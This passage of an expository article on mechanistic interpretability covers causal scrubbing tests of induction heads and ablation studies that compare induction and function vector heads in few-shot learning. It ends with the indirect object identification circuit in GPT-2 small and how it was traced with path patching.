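share recovered = (0.213 − loss after scrubbing) / 0.053

The surname "Dursley" shows what the usual description claims. The model reads it as three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". At the second "urs" in a text, an induction head should attend to the first "ley" and raise its logit. The description implies a claim about each of the head's three inputs:

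| Input to the induction heads | Claim | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Depend only on the current token, "urs" | 51% |
| Keys | Depend only on the previous-token head, which always reads one position back | 79% |
| Values | Depend only on the attended token, "ley" | 90% |
| All three | All the claims hold together | 35% |

When all three claims were tested together, the loss was about 0.194, closer to the scrambled model's loss than to the intact model's. The claim about the link between the two heads held up fairly well. The claim about queries held up worst, although it seems the least questionable of the three.

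These results did not surprise the team. Some of the Anthropic researchers who had written the standard account guessed roughly the right figure when the team described the experiment to them. They apparently already regarded the algorithm as a simplification, which is easy to miss in short descriptions of induction heads.

### Four refinements

The team then revised the hypothesis four times, using the recovered share as a guide:

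| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual description | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Typical effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Three consecutive tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Four first-layer heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Three of those heads simplified | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The first revision accounted for a side effect of the first layer. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the token at their own position, which changes that token's representation in a predictable way, and an induction head can learn to read the changed version. The team therefore let all first-layer heads contribute, but took their attention patterns from the unrelated text. This kept the heads' typical effect and removed anything that depended on how they responded to the actual text.

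The second revision let queries and keys depend on the current token and the two before it. In the example, both "D" and "urs" match the earlier occurrence, so a head that checks both has more evidence for predicting "ley" than one that checks only "urs".

The third change addressed heads whose attention varies so greatly between texts that a pattern taken from another text misrepresents them. For example, at the word "Democratic", one first-layer head also attended to every earlier "Democratic". The team left three such heads and the previous-token head entirely intact when computing queries and keys, which brought the total to 91%.

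However, this version of the hypothesis is less specific, since it is a claim that four heads matter with no account of what they do. In the fourth revision, the team claimed that three of them would have the same effect if they attended only to the current token. First-layer heads read only token embeddings, so attending to another copy of the same word has the same result as attending to the current one. To test this for the queries, the team split each head's output into the part it would produce under that rule and a remainder, then replaced the remainder with the one from the unrelated text. For the keys, they went back to the second hypothesis. The total fell to 86%.

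The team accepted the five-point drop because a vague hypothesis can easily recover a high share. The vaguest hypothesis, that everything matters, allows no replacements, so it recovers 100% and explains nothing. A more specific hypothesis allows more replacements, so it has more chances to fail.

The previous-token head does not always attend to the previous token. At the "ve" of "I've" it skips the apostrophe and attends to "I", and it also behaves unusually after "a" and "an". A further revision therefore sorted positions into typical and atypical ones and swapped attention patterns only within each group, which raised the total from 86% to 89%. The team acknowledged that this rule was also somewhat wrong, because it treats different exceptions as the same.

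The 86% deserves less weight than the 35% because the team revised the hypotheses while watching the score they later reported, whereas the usual description existed before the experiment. Both figures concern two heads in a single model.

### Why the share is not a true fraction

The recovered share can exceed 100% if scrubbing removes something that was hurting the predictions, and it can be negative if the scrubbed model does worse than the scrambled one. So a recovered share of 35% does not mean that the algorithm is 35% of the mechanism.

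The shares for separate claims do not add up either. The three claims of the usual description fall short by 49, 21 and 10 points. If these shortfalls added up, 20% would remain, but the measured joint figure was 35%. In every row of the table, the joint figure is within about one point of the product of the other three (for example, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 ≈ 0.36). This would be expected if each wrong claim removed a fixed proportion of the benefit the others had left, though the method does not guarantee it.

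The percentage recovered also depends on which loss the researcher defines as 0%. In the induction experiment, 0% is the loss when the two heads run on unrelated text. In the parenthesis experiment, it is the loss after shuffling the correct labels, so the 72% recovered by the most complete hypothesis there cannot be meaningfully compared with the induction results of 35% and 86%. The choice of predictions also affects the percentage, since the induction hypotheses recovered less when the team included all tokens.

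Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, wrote in the comments a few months later that he no longer knew how to interpret the numbers. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if the result had been 95%, but with much lower figures he could not tell whether it was mostly right with minor omissions or too incomplete to be useful. He proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail.

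### Idealised attention patterns

Another test from Redwood gave a more favourable result. Adam Scherlis, a researcher there, described it in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. His group also worked with two-layer attention-only models, but they replaced only a head's attention pattern with an idealised one and compared the resulting loss with the loss after ablating the whole head.

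For the previous-token head, a pattern that always attends exactly one position back recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head, an idealised pattern that attends to the first token of the text and to exact matches of the form [A][B] … [A] recovered about 65%. Adding two-token matches, [A][B][C] … [A][B], recovered another 10 percentage points.

Scherlis concluded that the heads roughly matched the published description, while the later team found the description wrong in important ways. These conclusions are compatible because replacing one attention pattern tests whether a simple rule describes where a head attends, but not where the head gets the information to follow that rule. The scrubbing test of the keys was harder because it also removed the influence of the other first-layer heads and took the previous-token head's attention from an unrelated text. That may be why the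 previous-token head looks almost perfect in one experiment and recovers 79% in the other.

Both experiments found that induction heads use more than one matching token, as did later studies. Saanum (2025) found that some heads learn to use the tokens before the match to attend to the successors that help with prediction. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) reports that small transformers trained on artificial sequences have two first-layer heads that copy information from one and two positions back. The second layer then attends to positions with a similar preceding context, without requiring an exact match.

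*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) extends the finding to ordinary language models reading prose. A position that follows a two-token match receives more than twice as much attention as one that follows a single-token match, and a position that follows a three-token match receives even more. Classic one-token induction accounts for less than 2% of all attention. This suggests that the simplest form of induction is unusual in natural text, but it does not show that induction is unimportant, because attention does not measure how much a head changes the prediction.

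Transformers do learn the textbook circuit when the task requires nothing else. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on a synthetic task that consists only of finding a match and copying what follows it. Around training step 200, just as the loss dropped, the first-layer heads became previous-token heads and the second-layer heads became induction heads. Redwood's heads had learned a more complicated version of the algorithm from web text, where extra context helps.

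### Two definitions of an induction head

Part of the disagreement comes from the term "induction head", which has two definitions. The mechanistic definition is the second head in the two-head algorithm, with a previous-token head supplying its keys. The behavioural definition is any head that does prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens, by any method. A head that runs the algorithm will pass the behavioural test, but a head that passes the test may instead match longer sequences or use a different method such as pointer arithmetic.

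The mechanistic definition of "induction head" comes from Elhage and colleagues, and the behavioural one from Olsson and colleagues. The latter admit that the earlier paper was vague, since it used the term for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together.

The two definitions cause confusion when an argument switches between them. A typical summary defines induction heads as a two-head circuit and then says they may be responsible for most in-context learning. But the second claim concerns large models, where researchers identify the heads by their scores, and the circuit was an incomplete description even in a two-layer model. Some accounts also wrongly describe prefix matching as attention to the earlier A instead of to B.

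A further problem with random tokens is that a head can use only the repetition. A head that does something more complicated in ordinary text may fall back on induction, and its score would show only this fallback. We don't know how many heads behave this way, but there are plausible examples. One is Olsson and colleagues' translation head. In GPT-2 small, several heads that score highly on both tests also have different roles in a circuit for identifying names.

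The test can also miss heads that use context in other ways. One way to find them is to replace the distant part of a text with unrelated material, give the altered text to a single head, and measure how much worse the predictions get. In GPT-2 small, some heads were sensitive to distant context despite low induction scores.

These objections matter less if the scores are used only to find candidate heads. Olsson and colleagues describe their measurements as a continuum on which some heads score far above chance. A continuous score is useful for choosing which heads to study closely, and for this purpose it does not have to show what those heads do. This is a good defence of the scores, but not of the paper's larger claim that similar circuits do most in-context learning in large models, which requires evidence about mechanisms.

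### Wrong hypotheses that pass

Causal scrubbing can accept a false hypothesis. Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, looked for such cases by testing the method on small artificial programs whose workings they knew. The method did well on a program that adds four digits in a fixed order. Across all 24 possible orders, hypotheses that got more of the computation wrong had a higher loss after scrubbing.

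It failed when errors cancelled out. In one example, a program adds up a list of numbers whose last entry is either 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. A false hypothesis says that the program ignores the last entry, so scrubbing replaces that entry at random:

- Half the time the new entry equals the old one, and the error stays at 2.
- A quarter of the time 1 becomes −1, which lowers the answer by 2 and reduces the error to 0.
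- A quarter of the time −1 becomes 1, and the error rises to 4.

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100%. Scheurer and colleagues recommend checking the loss on individual examples, where the changes would be obvious. Shlegeris replied that the average is sometimes what researchers want to explain. He also suggested an alternative: letting an adversary choose, from the replacements a hypothesis allows, those that make the hypothesis look worst.

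Cancellation can occur only when a model makes mistakes, which every language model does, so it could have inflated the 86% in the induction experiment. Because cancellation hides damage, it is less likely to explain a low figure such as 35%.

A hypothesis can also pass while describing the wrong algorithm, if that algorithm gives the same outputs. For positive numbers, checking whether 1/*x* is less than 1/*y* gives the same answer as checking whether *x* is greater than *y*, and causal scrubbing accepts either description of a program that compares the reciprocals. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) suggests limiting how a hypothesis may translate between the model's activations and the hypothesis's values, for example to linear functions, which would distinguish the two descriptions. Breaking the hypothesis into smaller steps can also help, because the test can then check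 each step.

Redwood Research had already described other weaknesses. The method cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It can also overrate a hypothesis that leaves out components working against the behaviour, because scrubbing them improves the predictions, which offsets damage elsewhere.

Researchers also disagreed about how strict such a test should be. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both Anthropic papers on induction heads, welcomed the method but worried that its standard for calling something a circuit was too high. Shlegeris came to think the explanations were at fault. In a later review, he wrote that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any model beyond toy size, and that the results had led Redwood to abandon interpretability within months. He thought few others had adopted causal scrubbing partly because it was awkward to implement and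 made their explanations look bad. Another commenter pointed to successful uses on very small models, including networks trained on modular arithmetic, where the published explanation held up well.

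## Few-shot learning: two measures, two sets of heads

Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence for large models, because ablating every head in turn would have taken too much computation. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) avoided this problem by ablating only the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. They also measured few-shot accuracy instead of the token-loss difference. Few-shot accuracy is the share of new cases a model gets right after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt.

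Because both measures are called "in-context learning", researchers have often treated results on one as evidence about the other. In later experiments, the two measures depended on largely different heads.

### Ablating the highest-scoring heads

Crosbie and Shutova studied Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They ablated the top 1% and the top 3% of heads by prefix-matching score (about 10 and 31 heads in Llama-3-8B) by replacing each head's output with its average over ordinary English text. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

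Their first tasks used patterns that the models were unlikely to know from training. In one, a sequence of four letters has the label "Foo" if it repeats a pair, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if the letters are random. In another, "Foo" means a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" means a piece of furniture followed by a profession. Without examples, both models score about 50%, which is chance. With ten examples, the accuracies were:

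| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% ablated | Random 1% ablated | Top 3% ablated | Random 3% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letter pairs | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, letter pairs | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

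The largest drop from ablating 1% of heads was 31.6 percentage points, for Llama-3-8B on letter pairs. On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much a model gains from ten examples compared with none. When Llama-3-8B classified sentences as subjective or objective, ablating the top 1% of heads removed 63.8% of this gain, while ablating random heads removed 11.8%. Hate speech detection was an exception, where ablating the chosen heads had no more effect than ablating random ones.

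To test whether these heads matter because of induction, Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. Blocking this attention in the top 1% of heads lowered Llama-3-8B's performance on letter pairs by 26.0 points, nearly as much as ablating the heads did. In InternLM2-20B, blocking lowered performance more than ablation did.

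This shows that the heads need to attend to those positions, but it doesn't show what they do with the information. The blocked positions include the labels of the earlier examples, which a head would need to read whether it copies a label or uses the labels to work out what the task is. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that they used the prefix-matching score as a proxy for induction heads and that their experiments could not rule out other mechanisms.

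### The function vector score

One such mechanism involves function vectors, each of which represents a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Researchers extract a function vector from the outputs of certain heads and add it to the residual stream while the model reads a prompt with no useful examples. If this works, the model performs the task.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the heads that carry function vectors with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Seven of the models belong to the open Pythia family, four are versions of GPT-2, and one is Llama 2. To find function vector heads, they used a score developed by Eric Todd and colleagues:

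1. Take many prompts for one task, each with ten worked examples and a new case. Average the head's output over these prompts.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "short" instead of "cold". The prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, then run it again with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1. The score is the increase in the probability of the right answer.

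As a formula, for head *a* and shuffled prompt *p̃* with right answer *y*:

function vector score = *f*(*p̃* | *a* := *ā*)[*y*] − *f*(*p̃*)[*y*]

Here *ā* is the average output from step 1, and *f*(…)[*y*] is the probability the model gives to *y*. Suppose that on a shuffled prompt, the model gives "late" a probability of 0.04 as the opposite of "early", and 0.10 after the replacement. The head's score on that prompt is the difference, 0.06. Yin and Steinhardt averaged the score over 37 tasks, with 100 prompts per task.

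This is activation patching in the denoising direction, using an average activation instead of a single one. Unlike the prefix-matching score, it measures how a head's output affects the model's answers.

Yin and Steinhardt also tested whether the selected heads encode the task. They added up the average outputs of the top 2% of heads and inserted the sum a third of the way through the layers. In most models, this restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling, but not in the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters.

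### Separate sets with related scores

For each model, Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by prefix matching with the top 2% by function vector score. No head was in both groups in seven of the 12 models, and the overlap was between 5% and 15% in the other five. Function vector heads tended to be in slightly later layers.

The two scores are still related. In most models, the function vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile for prefix matching, and the induction heads were about as high for function vector score. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, while a head at the 90th to 95th percentile ranks roughly 50th to 100th. A head can therefore miss the cutoff and still do far more prefix matching than most. The cutoff is also not very informative for very small models, since the smallest Pythia has 48 heads and its top 2% is a single head.

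Ablating the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores can also remove some heads that carry function vectors, so any damage might come from losing the function vectors.

### Ablation with exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt first ablated heads without correcting for this, removing between 1% and 20% of all heads. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the function vector heads. Ablating function vector heads reduced accuracy the most, particularly in larger models, but ablating induction heads still reduced it more than ablating random heads, which agrees with Crosbie and Shutova's result. As they removed more heads, the effects of the two ablations converged, but the two sets of ablated heads also overlapped more.

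They then used what they call ablation with exclusion. When ablating induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by function vector score and ablated the next-ranked head instead. Suppose heads P, Q and R have the highest prefix-matching scores, in that order, and Q is also a function vector head. Ordinary ablation of two heads would remove P and Q, while ablation with exclusion removes P and R. When ablating function vector heads, they likewise skipped any head in the top 2% by prefix-matching score.

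| Heads ablated | Effect on few-shot accuracy | Effect on token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, keeping top function vector heads | Similar to ablating random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | Larger than for function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function vector heads, keeping top induction heads | Large drop, with a widening gap from induction heads in larger models | Smaller, but the gap narrows in larger models |

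These results reverse the earlier interpretation of the few-shot ablations. In the larger models, most of the damage from ablating induction heads appears to come from heads that score highly on both measures. These models still perform few-shot tasks reasonably well without the other induction heads, as long as the top function vector heads remain. At 70 million parameters, however, ablating induction heads and ablating function vector heads affect few-shot accuracy about equally. In models below 160 million parameters, ablating either kind doesn't affect the token-loss difference much more than ablating random heads does.

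The measures may disagree because the token-loss difference mainly reflects copying, as Şahin and colleagues found, and because lists of worked examples are rare in ordinary text. A head that helps only with such lists would do little to lower the average loss at token 500.

Ablating only the induction heads with low function vector scores shows that those heads are dispensable, but not why the heads with high scores on both measures matter. The high-scoring heads stay in the model during this ablation, so the experiment would not detect whether they help by doing induction. The reverse ablation is more informative, since removing function vector heads with low prefix-matching scores still causes a large drop in few-shot performance.

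The comparison is also uneven because of how the heads were chosen. The function vector score selects heads for their effect on few-shot answers, which gives them an advantage in a test of few-shot accuracy. Testing on tasks that weren't used for selection shows that the heads' effect carries over to new tasks, but it doesn't remove this advantage. A more even comparison would select induction heads by their effect too, for example by how much ablating each one reduces copying.

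Neither score predicts how the importance of these heads changes with model size. Yin and Steinhardt found similar prefix-matching scores in small and large models and no clear trend in function vector scores, even though ablating the two sets of heads had increasingly different effects as models grew.

### Which heads come first

Yin and Steinhardt examined each of the seven Pythia models at eight points in training, using copies the developers had published. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rose sharply before levelling off or declining slightly. Function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, and their scores kept rising slowly until the end of training.

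Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function vector heads did. Function vector heads therefore don't seem to explain the earliest gains, although eight copies give only a rough timeline.

Many of the heads that ended up with high function vector scores had been induction heads first. Early in training, their prefix-matching scores were about as high as those of dedicated induction heads, and these scores fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no change in the opposite direction. They propose two possible explanations:

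- **Induction heads are an early version of function vector heads.** Models learn induction first because it is simpler, and some heads then replace it with a mechanism that works better. This fits the order of events, but some function vector heads had low prefix-matching scores throughout training.
- **Function vector heads combine induction with something else.** Their prefix-matching scores fall because they divide their attention between several jobs, while induction remains part of how they work. On this view, function vector heads without much induction should matter less, but ablating them reduced few-shot accuracy substantially.

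Yin and Steinhardt favour the first explanation and suggest testing it by removing induction heads during training.

### Training with less reward for copying

In the model that Şahin and colleagues trained without a reward for copying, only one of the 128 heads ever exceeded a prefix-matching score of 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. By the end of training, its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's.

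The altered model received feedback on fewer tokens, so the researchers trained a control model with the same number of tokens excluded at random from its feedback. After 5,000 of the 19,900 training steps, the altered model repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.5% for the control and 93.7% for the ordinary model.

The researchers then gave both fully trained models 34 "abstractive" tasks, in which the model has to produce the answer itself, such as the capital of a country or the past tense of a verb. The right answer sometimes appears in one of the worked examples, especially when a task has only a few possible answers, so they tested the models again with examples that never contained it.

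| Accuracy with five examples | Ordinary model | Less reward for copying |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks, standard prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| All 34 tasks, right answer excluded from examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Sentiment, standard prompts | 64.6% | 17.4% |
| Sentiment, right answer excluded from examples | 2.7% | 36.8% |
| Past tense, either kind of prompt | 55.3% | 78.2% |

On standard prompts, the two models showed a statistically significant difference on 22 tasks, and the altered model did better on 13 of them. When the examples excluded the right answer, it did better on 26 of 28. The second result overstates its advantage, because copying an answer from those examples is always wrong and the altered training suppresses such copying. The past-tense results are a fairer comparison because excluding the answer made no difference to either model's score.

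Two larger models, with 2.8 billion parameters each, gave similar results: the altered model scored 25.2% on standard prompts and the ordinary one 23.0%. Accuracy was low on many tasks in both experiments, and the 1-billion-parameter models translated only about 4% to 6% of words correctly. The results are therefore better evidence of how few-shot abilities begin to develop than of how a large, fully trained model uses them.

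Function vector heads still formed in the altered model and mattered for abstractive tasks. This counts against the idea that they need the usual sudden appearance of many strong induction heads. It doesn't rule out the weaker idea that a small amount of induction helps them form, because the altered model retained some ability to match prefixes and copy.

Şahin and colleagues also tried a stricter version of the training, which ignored tokens that merely resembled a copyable one. This removed 52.5% of the training signal and reduced accuracy on standard prompts to 10.9%. The stronger suppression may have removed something the tasks need, but it also removed many tokens unrelated to copying, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

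Treating the prefix-matching score as the mechanism itself can mislead researchers. In an earlier attempt, Şahin and colleagues added a penalty for prefix matching to the training loss. The scores fell, but the model could still repeat random sequences because its heads had learned to read the same information from a neighbouring position. The researchers therefore changed the reward for copying instead of penalising a particular attention pattern.

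### Training with extra copying

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, did the opposite and added copying exercises to the training data. Each exercise consisted of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At the start of training, an exercise preceded about half of the ordinary texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Other versions reversed the second 20 tokens, either always or with 50% probability. All models of a given size received the same amount of computation, so the exercises replaced some ordinary text.

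At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on ordinary text averaged 20.0% on 19 few-shot tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing the first item in a list. The three models whose training included copying exercises averaged between 14.7% and 15.2%. On 14 standard benchmarks, all four models scored between 23.6% and 24.3%.

Sabry and Belz conclude that strengthening the signs of induction in a model does not ensure that the model uses it to perform tasks. Their smaller models support this to some extent. The exercises made induction appear in earlier layers and in slightly more heads, without a clear gain in accuracy. At 1 billion parameters, however, where the difference in accuracy was largest, the ordinary model was more accurate and also showed more signs of induction. It had higher early peaks in induction score, and 12 of its selected heads had positive scores, compared with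 six in the model trained on forward copying.

Their ablations provide some support for induction heads. Sabry and Belz removed the head with the highest induction score in every layer and compared the result with removing one random head per layer. The table shows the relative change in average few-shot accuracy for the models with 1 billion parameters:

| Training data | Top induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
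|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| Forward copying added | −14.5% | −2.6% |
| Reverse copying added | −12.9% | +0.7% |
| Both directions added | −8.7% | −4.0% |

For the ordinary model, the drop is from 20.0% to about 16.1%. Sabry and Belz suggest that this model relies on a few important induction heads, while the others spread the work across more heads. But they did not exclude function vector heads from the ablation, so the drop could partly come from losing those heads. Their tasks also favour copying, since ten of the 19 require the model to select an item from a list in the prompt.

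### What each side can still claim

Crosbie and Shutova can still claim that the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores matter for few-shot performance in the two models they tested. Yin and Steinhardt found the same in their first ablations and dispute only the explanation. They did not repeat Crosbie and Shutova's experiment with exclusion, and differences between the tasks could affect the result. In the letter and word tasks, the model chooses between labels that appear in the prompt, while 32 of the 45 tasks in Yin and Steinhardt's study are classed as abstractive.

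Copying helps when the answer is in the prompt. On these tasks, Şahin and colleagues' altered model did worse than the ordinary model in all but one of the comparisons that showed a significant difference. When asked to choose the first of three items, it was right 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model. The sentiment results suggest that copying also helps with classification, where the examples show the model which labels it can use.

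Olsson and colleagues' claim about the token-loss difference also partly holds, since induction heads affect it more than function vector heads do in most of the models tested. The case for function vector heads is strongest for few-shot tasks in models above 1 billion parameters, particularly when the model cannot copy the answer. Even there, the average depends on which tasks are included, and induction heads would probably matter more on a benchmark with more list selection or classification.

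## Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) started from a behaviour of GPT-2 small and looked for all the heads responsible for it, whereas the studies of induction heads started from a type of head and examined what it contributes. The team, from Redwood Research, found a circuit of 26 heads that researchers still use to test new methods. Some of these are induction heads, but their function in this circuit is not to copy text.

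### The task and its algorithm

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small strongly prefers "Mary" to "John" as the next word. Mary is the indirect object of the second clause and John is its subject, so Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. They chose it because the sentences are meaningful English and because a short, readable algorithm solves it:

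1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Each step suggests a kind of component to look for, which makes the hypothesis easier to test. This also makes IOI a convenient choice, so Sharkey and colleagues' "streetlight" objection applies to IOI.

The prompts come from 15 sentence templates, each with the names in either order. Wang and colleagues filled them with 100 English first names and a short list of places and objects, all single tokens.

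### Two measures of the same behaviour

The main metric is the logit difference, in this case the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averages 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the right name has the higher logit in 99.3% of them. The average probability of the right name is only 49%.

These figures are compatible because they compare "Mary" with different alternatives. A logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John" (e^3.56 ≈ 35), but roughly half of the probability goes to words other than the two names, since "gave a drink to" can also continue with "the" or "his".

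The logit difference therefore does not show how the model comes to expect a name at all, as in the "Orla Venn" example. Averaging it also hides the few prompts on which the model prefers the wrong name.

Probability takes competing words into account, but changes in it are harder to interpret. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) argues that measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. The IOI circuit contains two such heads.

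### Why a later audit reports 80%

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, report that GPT-2 small answers 79.7% of 300 IOI prompts correctly. Across five random sets of prompts, the figure ranged from 79.7% to 85.7%. They describe this as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but Wang and colleagues did not report this kind of accuracy.

The audit lets the model write a continuation, always taking the most probable token, and counts a success only if the first word is exactly the right name. "Mary" therefore has to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary, whereas the 99.3% figure only requires it to be more probable than "John". *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the two-name result on 100,000 new prompts, where the model made 884 errors and was 99.1% correct.

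The audit's prompts were also less varied, with four templates and eight objects, and one object accounted for most of the failures. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone hands over "the keys", compared with 19 of the other 255. Without the "keys" prompts, its accuracy would be 92.5%.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi considered whether the word "keys" interferes with the choice of name, but they do not report what the model wrote instead, so their results cannot show this. "Gave the keys to" continues naturally with "the", as in "the car", and the audit would count that as a failure even if the model still preferred Mary to John. But some of the failures could be real confusions. Zhang and colleagues studied 137 prompts on which the model prefers the wrong name. In an extended version of the circuit, they replaced what certain heads read from the object with what those heads would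 read from "snack", and the right name then scored higher on 107 of the prompts. Comparing the logits of the two names on the "keys" prompts would show which failures are real confusions.

### Path patching

Ordinary patching of a head changes everything downstream of it, so the result mixes the head's direct effect on the output with its effects through other heads. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate the two. For every prompt, they made a second one from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". No name repeats, so the second prompt has no correct answer.

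To test whether a head affects some receiver directly, they proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, giving the head under test its output from the three-name prompt and holding every other head at its original output.
3. Record what the receiver would get in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

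The receiver can be the final state of the residual stream, or the query, key or value input of another head. The MLP layers recompute in step 2, so an effect that reaches the receiver "directly" may pass through them but not through another attention head. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. They worked backwards from the output, and search programs have since partly automated this process.

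### From the output back to the repeated name

Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 had the largest positive effect on the logits. (The first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero.) On average, 59% of their attention from the final "to" goes to Mary. The more each head attends to a name, the more it raises that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. Wang and colleagues call these heads name movers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names but lower their logits, and patching these "negative name movers" increased the logit difference. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads make the model less confident and so reduce its loss when it is wrong.

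To find out why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John, Wang and colleagues looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries. They found four (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), which attend from the final "to" to the second "John". Patching these heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John". The heads normally steer attention away from the subject, which is why they are called S-inhibition heads.

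An S-inhibition head could pass on which name to avoid or which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated these signals by patching in the heads' outputs from altered prompts. Exchanging Mary and the first John, for example, inverts the position signal but leaves the name signal as it was. The resulting logit differences were:

| | Original position | Inverted position |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
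| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits all six values with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · *position* + 0.99 · *name*

Here *position* is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one, and *name* is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal. Inverting both makes the model prefer John almost as strongly as it had preferred Mary.

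The position signal must come from heads that compare the two Johns. Path patching into the values of the S-inhibition heads identified two duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first, and two induction heads, which attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first. The induction heads rely on previous-token heads, as in the standard two-head algorithm, where they would then predict "went". Here, the S-inhibition heads instead use their output as a pointer to the first John.

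Wang and colleagues tested this by patching the duplicate-token and induction heads together. Changing the position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the names but keeping their positions had less than 8% of that effect. The experiment supports the idea of a pointer but does not show how the heads encode it, and the team did not have time to check the mechanism in the weights.

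### A score for each role

Path patching shows that a head matters to a particular receiver. To check what the head does, Wang and colleagues used a separate test for each role:

| Role | Heads | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | Copy score | Above 95%, against under 20% for an average head |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Copy score with the head's output reversed | 98%, against 12% for an average head |
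| S-inhibition | 4 | Effect of altered name and position signals | Both matter, position more |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attention to the same token's earlier occurrence | Two of the three rank in the model's top three |
| Induction | 4 | Prefix matching and copying | Two of the four rank in the top five for prefix matching |
| Previous-token | 2 | Attention to the preceding token | The two highest scores in the model |
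| Backup name mover | 8 | Direct effect on the logits after removal of the name movers | Above a 2% cutoff |

The copy score simulates a head that attends only to one name. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at that name after the first MLP layer, then multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix. The score is the share of 1,000 samples in which that name's logit was among the five highest. Olsson and colleagues' copying score measures a similar property, but it uses random tokens and a different formula, so the two scores are not comparable.

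The tests for duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads used 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. If a head does well on these sequences, that is good evidence that its role is general. Three heads, which Wang and colleagues call "fuzzy", fit their labels less well. Head 0.10 attends to earlier occurrences of a name but does not stand out on random tokens, and the attention of heads 5.8 and 5.9 is diffuse.

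### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues then tested the 26 heads as a whole. Let *F* be the average logit difference, *M* the full model and *C* the circuit. They run the circuit by replacing every head output outside it with that head's average over three-name prompts from the same template. This removes information about which name repeats but keeps the grammar. They set three criteria:

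- **Faithfulness:** |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small. The circuit should do the task about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** |*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)| should be small for every set *K* of heads in the circuit, where "\" means "without". The circuit and the model should respond alike to the same damage.
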